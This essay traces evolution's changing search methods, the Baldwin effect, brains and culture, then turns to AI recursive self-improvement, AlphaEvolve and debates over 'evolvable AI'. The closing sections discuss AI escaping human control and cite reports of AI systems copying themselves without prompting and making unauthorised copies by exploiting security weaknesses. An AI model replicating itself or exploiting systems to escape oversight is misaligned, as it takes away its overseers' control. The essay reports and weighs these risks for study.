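where *S* is the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the environment, *N*<sub>e</sub> is effective population size and *b* is a constant. Raising *N*<sub>e</sub> from 10,000 to 100 million would double *K*, and so would doubling *S*. If *K* is proportional to the number of genes, the formula fits two patterns in bacteria, since species in varied environments such as soil and species with large populations tend to have more genes.

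Adjusting *S* can easily hide a poor fit between the formula and the data. Humans, for example, have between four and five times as many genes as *E. coli* and a far smaller effective population, so *S* would have to be about eight times as high for humans. Without an independent measurement of *S*, nobody can say whether that value is wrong.

The first principle has a similar problem. When variants beat one another in a cycle, no fixed loss function can decrease with every replacement. The theory can count competitors as part of the environment, but then the loss function changes with the population. Vanchurin and colleagues call the thermodynamic theory highly abstract and say it needs testing against data. So far it is mainly a common vocabulary for learning and evolution, and it gives no reason to think that evolution's search improved at any particular transition.

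### How rare are the improvements?

Yudkowsky is right that a change to the search needs early support from selection. The mutations in the bacterial switch had that support, as did the connections in the simulated networks and the doubled genome of the snowflake yeast. Even so, changes to the supply of mutations are common, at least in microbes. Six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations evolved high mutation rates, as did two of the four groups in the cellulose experiment, and a third group in that experiment evolved the local switch.

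Most of these changes help only in particular conditions. A mutator helps while large improvements are available, and the bacterial switch helps while two environments alternate. Even in group B, lineages that had gained extra repeats periodically went back to a single copy under the original, more lenient rules. The simulated networks were prepared for new combinations of familiar modules, but not for a new module.

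Changes that help in almost any environment, such as sex and accurate copying, do seem much rarer, so Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for them, but accurate copying probably improved in many small steps. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue that variation, selection and inheritance all change as organisms evolve, because development affects which variants appear, ecological relationships affect which ones succeed, and ways of reproducing affect what offspring inherit. A few large changes may still have mattered more than all the small ones, but evolution's way of searching also changed between them.

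## Are brains a second optimizer?

Natural selection can build organisms that do some searching for solutions themselves. A rat that learns to press a lever for food tries several actions and keeps the one that works, within an afternoon and without any change in its genes. This is a kind of optimization, but most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Brains can rival selection as a source of new designs only if something preserves their results.

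### Testing ideas before acting

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) sorts organisms into four kinds by how they test possible behaviours.

- Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and selection tests it by whether they survive and reproduce.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward.
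- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first check possible actions against information about the world stored in their brains.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with the help of tools and words that others have designed.

Suppose an animal is looking for the one edible plant among ten, and each wrong plant has a 10% chance of killing it. If it tastes them in random order, it has about a 65% chance of living to find the right one. If its brain correctly rules out seven of the nine wrong plants beforehand, its chance rises to about 90%. The information that rules them out has to come from selection on the animal's ancestors or from its own earlier learning.

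Dennett calls his scheme "outrageously oversimplified", and many animals probably belong in different classes for different tasks. It is still useful here because it shows where the testing happens. A bad idea kills a Darwinian creature, wastes a Skinnerian creature's time and may injure it, and does almost no harm to a Popperian creature.

### A needle in a haystack

Learning might also help selection to find better genes. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals at first have to learn can later become innate. Learning doesn't change the genes an animal passes on, but animals born with part of the behaviour learn the rest sooner, so they leave more offspring. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

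In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested the idea with an extreme case. Their simulated organisms had 20 possible connections in a neural network, each controlled by one gene, and only one arrangement was useful. Each gene came in three versions. One made the connection correctly, another made it incorrectly, and the third left a switch that the organism could set by learning. The organisms learned by guessing all the switch settings at random until the network worked.

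The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could make up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were switches. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on guess number *g* as

1 + 19 (1 − *g*/1000).

An organism born with the right network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. For organisms with no wrong genes, the formula gives the following averages.

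| Connections left to learning | Chance of finding the network in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | present at birth | 20 |
| 1 | practically certain | 19.96 |
| 5 | practically certain | 19.4 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

Without learning, one of the 1,048,576 combinations of right and wrong genes has a fitness of 20 and all the others have a fitness of 1, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. Learning surrounds the spike with a slope that selection can climb. However, organisms with even one wrong gene still have a fitness of 1, and only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes.

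The average guess in the first generation has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success, no better than a blind guess. But 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each make nearly that many guesses before they reproduce. Once an organism succeeds, its offspring inherit many of its right genes and need fewer guesses. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes disappear by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% right genes and 45% switches.

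Hinton and Nowlan conclude that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources. Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, about a fiftieth of the number that blind search would need on average. But these organisms can make up to 20 million guesses between them, so the search looks efficient only if we assume that making a guess uses far fewer resources than producing an organism. That assumption is usually fair for real animals.

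### Did learning make the difference?

The original simulation ended with nearly half the genes still set as switches. Selection against the last few is weak, since an organism with one switch is only 0.2% less fit than one with none. Fontanari and Santos therefore object that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To find out whether the learned behaviour became innate, they continued the simulation until every organism had the same genes. The right network became fully innate in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in 10 million.

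That difference depends on the starting conditions. Half the genes began as switches, which are useless to an organism that cannot learn. If the non-learners instead start with half their genes right and half wrong, the formula Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results gives a success rate of about 14%, almost as high as the learners' rate.

Hinton and Nowlan also argued that a population without learning would lose the right combination even after finding it, because mating would break the combination up. A rough calculation contradicts this. An organism with a fitness of 20 takes part in about 39 matings, and if its partners have random genes, about 1 in 19 of the offspring inherits the whole combination. That makes two such offspring on average, enough for the combination to spread. In simulations by Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, reported in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect,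 and the speeding up of evolution*, the combination also took over quickly once it appeared. In the paper's subtitle, they call the speeding up of evolution an "illusion".

Learning helps a great deal when the right versions of genes are rare, so "illusion" is too strong. If only a tenth of the genes start out right and another tenth wrong, Fontanari and Santos put the advantage at 24 orders of magnitude. In other conditions, learning can hold evolution back, because animals that learn a behaviour easily gain little from being born with it. According to Morgan and colleagues' (2020) summary of the theory, plasticity (the ability to change during life) makes useful traits appear sooner but become genetically fixed later. In the simulations in *Facilitation of evolution by plasticity scales with phenotypic complexity* (Burtsev, Anokhin and Bateson, 2024), plasticity helped organisms with low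 mutation rates accumulate adaptations much faster.

Selection also does not adjust the amount of learning to suit evolution. Fontanari and Santos found that, with 20 genes, the right network was most likely to become innate if organisms could make roughly 250 guesses. But when the number of guesses was heritable, it did not evolve to that value.

Cooperation, like learning, can turn a spike in the fitness landscape into a slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting organisms into groups of four that succeeded if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16. Both simulations depend on a reward for being partly right. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise lack such rewards, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that landscapes with a lone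 spike exist in nature. We therefore can't assume that animals evolved faster once they could learn.

### Transitions in cognition

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a separate list of five transitions in learning, beginning with the first nervous systems that could learn and ending with symbols. The third is unlimited associative learning, in which an animal can learn to value new combinations of sights, sounds or actions and then build further learning on what it has learned. It resembles unlimited heredity because the possible associations far outnumber those that any animal will ever form. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that it made conscious experience possible.

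In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein distrust lists of impressive abilities because people tend to choose abilities that make humans look special. They instead distinguish five types of nervous system organization by how information moves through them.

| Organization | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish | Coordination of a body through local connections, and simple learning |
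| Centralized | Flatworms | A brain that combines several senses and directs the whole body |
| Recurrent | Insects | Feedback that keeps information active, so that the animal can link events separated in time |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Interacting loops that work in parallel and can model the results of an action |
| Reflective | Humans | Deliberate changes in how the brain handles a task, often with the help of language |

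Each change could have spread because it saved resources. For example, a network with feedback can reuse the same neurons several times to do work that would otherwise need extra layers. Such savings matter because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy.

These criteria differ from those for major transitions in individuality. When insects evolved recurrent brains, the insect remained the unit that reproduced, but its descendants could evolve different kinds of cognition. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, concludes that the two lists of transitions don't overlap, although both kinds of transition expand what evolution can produce. By contrast, *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) would widen the original framework to cover biological units at every level of organization.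 Saberi's separation is clearer because it doesn't use one term for both a new kind of individual and a new kind of brain.

Barron and colleagues do not claim that later brains are better. A nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and feedback networks need more training than simpler ones. They also describe an effect of learning on evolution that does not involve innate behaviour. If animals can cope with a new environment by learning, fewer of them die, and the population keeps more of its genetic variety. Selection then changes the population less at first but has more variants to act on later.

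### Pieces but not players

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky calls animal brains "pieces but not players" in the history of optimization. A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge dies with it. Brains also lacked evolution's generality. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Dennett describes an experiment that supports this view of beavers, in which a researcher played recordings of running water through loudspeakers and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Selection had produced most of the design for dams, and the beavers applied it even where it made no sense.

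According to Yudkowsky, humans differ from other animals because language and writing let skills accumulate. People can now design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. But some other animals also seem to pass on skills. Chimpanzees in some groups fish for termites with prepared sticks, while those in other groups ignore the same food. Learning can also influence which genes survive, through the Baldwin effect, even if the knowledge itself is lost. Neither process has given another species anything like human technology.

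Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) presents the change as a dialogue between two observers who have never encountered intelligence and are watching the first humans learn to talk. The Believer expects brains to design complex machinery about a thousand times faster than evolution. The Skeptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, and that a hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell. The Believer replies that the first replicator would have seemed just as implausible to anyone who judged it by what had come before.

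When the Skeptic asks for a mechanism, the Believer answers "Abstraction", meaning that a brain can use a few results to draw conclusions about designs it has never tried. The strings of 100 digits used earlier to illustrate optimization power show how this could help. The climbing procedure needed about 450 switches on average to get from 50 ones to 100. A person who noticed that every successful switch had turned a zero into a one could simply write 100 ones. Natural selection can carry forward a bias from past environments, but it can't state a rule and apply it to every digit at once. (A person who guesses the wrong rule can of course make a hundred mistakes just as quickly.)

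A reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky answered that it wasn't, and that if it had proved anything, the debate would have been over. He said he mainly wanted to stop people from dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd. The dialogue does that well. But Yudkowsky knew which observer would be right, and he could have written an equally persuasive Believer for an innovation that failed. As another commenter wrote, the dialogue makes radical change seem possible without making it probable.

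### Puzzle boxes

Experiments give better evidence about why results accumulate in humans. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and another four had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

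The children taught one another, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did little or none of this. The correlation doesn't show that teaching caused the children's success, and an artificial box may suit children better than apes. But all the groups had time for individual trial and error, so the results suggest that cumulative culture needs more than the ability to learn.

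Later experiments narrowed the gap by showing that social learning can spread behaviour that other species fail to invent. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees had spent three months without working out how to get food from a device. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn from trained bees to open a two-step box that none had managed to open alone. In both experiments, however, people had supplied the invention by training the first animals.

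Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2025 that other animals' cultures can also accumulate improvements, and that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended. This resembles the distinction between limited and unlimited heredity. A bird population might improve its song for generations and then run out of possible improvements, whereas people can combine words and techniques into an almost unlimited range of new instructions. If Morgan and Feldman are right, language matters less for preserving results than for the variety of results it can preserve.

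### Culture or a better brain?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) disputes a forecast that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans once did. He thinks culture caused the human jump. Animals do billions of steps of learning in each generation, but selection on genes preserves very little of what they learn before they die. Once humans could hand down even a small part of their learning, progress became much faster.

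Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.26 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture keeps the equivalent of about 126,000 updates in the time natural selection takes one step. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

This calculation treats half a second of learning as equal to a whole generation of selection, which acts on thousands of organisms at once. In the earlier example based on Hledík and colleagues, the limit for a sexual species with an effective population of 10,000 was 600 bits per generation. If each brain update stored one bit, one person would contribute about 126,000 bits to culture, or 210 times that limit. The true ratio could be higher, because selection usually falls well short of its limit, or lower, because many people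 learn the same things. Culture is faster than genetic evolution, but the figure of 100,000 is a guess.

Pope's explanation does not require a sudden improvement in the brain. If a group invents ten new skills each generation and forgets half of its existing ones, it levels off at 20 skills. If it forgets only a tenth, it levels off at 100, and if it forgets a hundredth, at 1,000. Better transmission can therefore multiply the group's skills by 50 without making it more inventive. If old skills also help people invent new ones, the number of skills can grow even faster.

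Pope and Yudkowsky agree on this point more than the title of Pope's essay suggests. Both say that what animals learned was lost until humans found a way to pass it on. They differ over what made the change possible and what it implies for other optimizers. Pope holds that individual brains had been growing more capable at a smooth rate all along. But chimpanzees also have large brains, long childhoods and some traditions, and Pope's argument doesn't explain why their culture never grew as human culture did. The puzzle-box experiment suggests that humans are better at teaching and copying, and those abilities depend partly on brains that selection had changed. Culture explains the speed of the jump, but a modest change in brains or social behaviour may have started it.

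Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, reviewed this dispute in 2025 and named three ingredients of progress: generating possibilities, selecting among them and accumulating the results. Pope concentrates on accumulation, while Byrnes also emphasizes selection, meaning people's ability to judge whether an idea makes sense without being taught the answer. A culture that preserved every idea equally well would fill up with bad ones. Mathematicians can extend their subject only because they can tell a sound proof from a faulty one. This is a good reason not to explain human progress by transmission alone.

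### Goals other than fitness

Even if human culture counts as a second optimizer, it does not optimize for whatever natural selection favours. In their 2019 paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Most organisms, they say, follow rules of thumb that selection has already tested. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, and few of them want to make their genes more common. Humans can therefore do things that selection has not tested and that lower their fitness, such as deciding not to have children.

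Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why selection would produce such goals. A baby can feel pain and learn to avoid it, but it can't calculate how an injury will affect the number of its descendants. Pain, hunger and affection worked well enough as substitutes in the conditions in which they evolved. Contraception let people have sex without having children. South Korea's fertility rate in 2023 was 0.72 children per woman, about a third of the rate needed to replace the population.

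Pope agrees that human goals differ from genetic fitness, but disputes that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. Because each person's brain learns from rewards and errors throughout life, he sees ancient and modern humans as more like two fresh copies of a learning system, trained on different experiences, than like one finished system in new surroundings. This correction is useful because much of what people want depends on their upbringing. But genes still help determine what a brain finds rewarding, and those genes spread under conditions that no longer exist. Both lifetime learning and a changed environment can therefore contribute to the gap between human goals and genetic fitness.

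Pope goes too far when he calls the mismatch "near-total". The human population has grown from probably only a few million before farming to more than 8 billion now, largely because people used culture to get food and avoid disease. Pursuing these goals usually helped their genes too. The conflict is clearest where people can satisfy a desire without the effect it used to have on reproduction. A reliable contraceptive scores well by its designers' standards and poorly by genetic fitness, so the achievements of brains and natural selection can't be added on a common scale.

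## What has been inferred about AI from the transitions?

Writers have drawn two conclusions about AI from this history. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to rewrite itself could improve in a way that nothing on Earth has. Several biologists suggest that AI may be a major transition, because it could lead to a new kind of evolving individual. Either claim could be true without the other, since a program can rewrite itself without having descendants, and a new kind of individual might evolve slowly.

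### The recursion argument

Yudkowsky bases his conclusion on the distinction between the object level and the meta level. He does not set the argument out formally in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, but it has roughly this structure:

1. Natural selection rarely changed its own workings, and humans have never redesigned the human brain, so each of these optimizers worked at a roughly constant rate.
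2. Their products still improved faster and faster, because each innovation opened the way to others.
3. When an innovation did change the optimizer, as sex and science did, everything went faster afterwards.
4. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite all of it would have no fixed part that does the optimizing.
5. Each improvement would make the AI enough better at finding the next one to keep the process going.
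6. Its progress over time would therefore look completely different from all earlier growth, and trends from biology or economics would be a poor guide to it.

The laws of physics would still be fixed, but they do not do the optimizing. Yudkowsky accepts that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being told to rewrite its brain. He also calls the whole argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

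The first premise is weaker than Yudkowsky thought, because evolution's products have often altered mutation rates and the strength of selection without setting off runaway improvement. He could reply that those changes were small and undirected, whereas an AI could deliberately choose large ones. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the fifth premise.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the fifth premise to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out if it leads to fewer. Similarly, an AI's improvements might lead to further improvements that are larger or smaller than the ones before. In the pessimistic case, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. If 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement,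 adding those 6.908 units to the work raises the yield only to 6.915.

### What hominid brains suggest

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he treats the energy they use as part of a budget shared among the organs. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. A fourfold increase in size accompanied a very large gain in ability, which counts against the idea that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more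 hardware.

He admits that we can infer little from this about how large the returns were. Difficult births may have kept heads from growing further. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the returns on size may also have levelled off.

He makes a similar argument about time. On the dates he uses, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, so progress did not slow down. Selection on brains might have intensified enough to hide falling returns, but he thinks there was little room for this. A mutation with an advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about

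2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, he argues, evolution would nearly have stopped.

The formula allows for smaller advantages than he suggests. A mutation with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 26,000 generations to spread, or roughly 660,000 years at 25 years per generation. Many such mutations can spread at once, and five million years is long enough for several rounds of them. The benefit of each improvement could therefore have fallen thirtyfold without stopping brain evolution.

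Yudkowsky also expects that if returns had been falling, other species would have nearly caught up with humans. This is unconvincing, because other species may not have been under selection for the same ability. No other living animal has a trunk as capable as an elephant's, but this does not show that trunks became easier to improve as they grew longer.

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from shared knowledge rather than better individual brains, as Pope also argues. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and that it can be crossed only once. He replies that AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills directly, so humans may be only slightly past the threshold. But he concedes that the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit. It is unclear from human history which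 view is right, because only one species has accumulated knowledge on this scale.

High returns on improving hominid brains would matter for AI only if they carried over to engineering. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each step easier than natural selection did, because they can imagine a complete design before any part of it works. Natural selection, by contrast, has produced a freely rotating wheel only a few times, for example in the enzyme that makes ATP. Even if every step is easier for engineers, the last ones could still be the hardest. Yudkowsky considers this unlikely, and says he would be astonished if it took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. That comparison is less useful for language models. They learn from text that humans wrote, so they never passed through a stage like *Homo erectus*, and the order in which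 abilities evolved is a poor guide to which improvements will be hard for them.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson replies that a system with the full ability to change its own meta level need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Mutator bacteria illustrate the difference, since they have changed how their own variation arises, but most of them suffer for it over time. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that a foolish AI would gain nothing by rewriting itself, but they disagree about how soon an AI would become wise enough to benefit. The history of life contains no example of an optimizer that understood its own design.

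### How strong is the feedback now?

Economists have turned the fifth premise into something that companies could measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would accelerate its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power for training. In their basic model, researchers and AI systems together make training algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

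*a* + *bc* > 1.

- *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements changes when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI.
- *b* is the percentage by which that rate rises when AI is 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

The value of *a* is usually well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. AI's contribution, *bc*, would have to exceed 1 − *a*. If *a* were 0.4 and *c* were 0.5, *b* would have to exceed 1.2.

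A small change in the total greatly changes what follows. Suppose algorithmic efficiency first doubles in 12 months and the total then stays constant.

| *a* + *bc* | Months taken by the first four doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth continues |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months |

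Nothing real becomes infinite, so the total would eventually have to fall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a growth spurt that begins with the total above the threshold and ends with it below.

Cunningham and colleagues also tentatively estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply research productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for gains of 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the gain per point has recently been increasing, so they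 do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, and faster coding speeds up research only if coding was what held it back. If AI did 90% of research work a hundred times faster while people did the remaining 10% at the old speed, research would go only about nine times faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments or of good data could also limit research. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

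*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related model in which rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining recursion. Growth may be rapid because the baseline rate of research is high, and delays can hide a strong feedback loop for some time. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much delays matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but some of these came from fission products that took time to decay, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes. With the same average but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

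Attempts to build self-improving systems have also run into limits. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* states that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, and mentions Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers. However, that method leaves the model unchanged, so its limits are weak evidence about systems that help to train their successors.

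### Selection with a programmer in the loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines natural selection's method with a source of variation that evolution never had. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts.
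2. It shows them to Gemini, Google's language model, and asks for a change to the code.
3. It runs the new program and scores it automatically.
4. It stores promising programs in the database, where they can become parents of later ones.

Selection works here much as it does in Avida, but the mutations are different. A random mutation changes one instruction without regard to what the program does. Gemini can change many lines at once, guided by what it has learned from other people's code and by the scores of earlier attempts. Selection is still useful because many of Gemini's proposals fail. In DeepMind's tests, the system did worse when it started every attempt from the original program instead of building on earlier successes.

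AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previously known method of its kind needed 49. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. This is a case of an AI system improving the process that produces it, but the feedback loop was weak. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress.

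Most of AlphaEvolve's meta level also stayed fixed. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions, and Gemini's parameters did not change during the search. AlphaEvolve is a clearer case of an optimizer than natural selection by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, because it contains an explicit objective.

### Evolvable AI

In AlphaEvolve, people control which programs reproduce. Szathmáry, one of the two founders of transition theory, worries about what might happen if they lost that control. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

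The difference matters because selection in an open environment favours whatever leaves more copies. Müller and colleagues point to decades of experiments with digital organisms, in which cheating and parasitism arose even in very simple systems. The parasitic RNAs described earlier evolved in the same way, without intelligence. AI could therefore become a dangerous replicator without human-level ability. It might also evolve faster than organisms. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could inherit what their predecessors had learned and improve by design instead of depending on useful mutations. Müller and colleagues recommend controls on replication and want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material.

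The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close this danger is. His Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) summarises an argument he made with another philosopher, Simon Friederich. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in a minimal sense, since developers keep some variants and discard others. But they argue that the more that intelligent planners direct this process, the less it resembles natural selection. They see it as closer to domestication, and think developers can select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. They agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

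In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, a breeder who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. They also cite preprints reporting that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They argue that such abilities could lead from breeding to uncontrolled evolution.

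Copying is only part of evolution, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the reported cases are not yet a result of evolution. Exact copies of a model inherit its traits but don't differ from one another, so selection has nothing to act on. A laboratory test of self-copying gives little evidence about whether copies would begin to vary and compete on computers whose owners are trying to remove them.

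In their reply, they also say that under uncertainty, when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That reasoning can justify precautions, but it is not evidence that the outcome is near. They also point out that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks shares their intuition, but their argument draws on his, so his agreement is not fully independent. Boudry has the better case about present systems, which people still train, select and pay to run. His case depends on that control continuing, and it would weaken quickly if systems could obtain computing power and modify their copies by themselves.

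In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a whole system of agents is, as well as the abilities of the model inside it. That seems sensible, because a harmless model could become part of an evolving system if other software copied and altered it.

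### Three routes to a composite individual

Rainey, whose bacteria evolved the mutation switch, is more interested in whether humans and AI could become parts of the same individual. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could eventually cause selection to act on humans and AI together. Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways this might begin.

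- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Large AI systems influence how people communicate, decide and perhaps reproduce, and they keep improvements when developers update them. Rainey thinks present language models broadly fit this description. They may change which people leave more descendants, but no combination of human and AI reproduces as a unit.
- **AI that reproduces.** Lineages of AI enter lasting partnerships with humans, as bacteria did with the ancestors of eukaryotic cells. The partners' interests may conflict, so the partnership would need some way to restrain cheating.
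- **AI that families inherit.** Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. Families would then pass on human and AI traits together, and selection could favour some combinations over others.

Rainey calls a transition of the third kind autogenic, because the new partner originates within the lineage it later joins. His closest biological comparison is the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils, which began as the animals' own cells and became separate evolving lineages. These tumours remained parasites, but he thinks a lineage that arises within its host could instead become part of the host's reproduction, as the cheating cells did in the bacterial mats.

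The inherited route has a timing problem. Suppose 1% of families have a combination that leaves 10% more descendants per generation. That combination would take 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, to reach half the population. Throughout that time, each family's AI would have to resemble the parents' AI more than other families' AI. But people now replace their software every few years, and a company can send all its users the same update in a day, which removes the differences between families that selection would need.

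Businesses are a more plausible candidate than families because they can multiply much faster. Companies compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI might come to contain a company's routines and accumulated knowledge in a form that could be copied to a new site with new staff. Competition might then favour the combinations of AI and staff that most reliably produced similar offspring, and these businesses might retain the employees who complied best with the AI. Franchises already copy a company's routines this way, but their head offices still decide which branches open, and a composite individual would need its own lines of descent.

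If a composite of humans and AI did evolve, humans might not control it. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, while its archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, necessary but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that evolving as a unit would not necessarily make a composite think as one.

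### AI as symbiosis

Agüera y Arcas, who worked on the experiments with self-copying programs, thinks the transition has already begun. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he describes AI as a new symbiosis between people and machines. He places it in a series with farming, cities, industry and electrification. In his view, the coal-burning engine gave humanity a new metabolism, much as mitochondria did for the eukaryotic cell. He thinks AI adds large numbers of machines that can model and predict the world.

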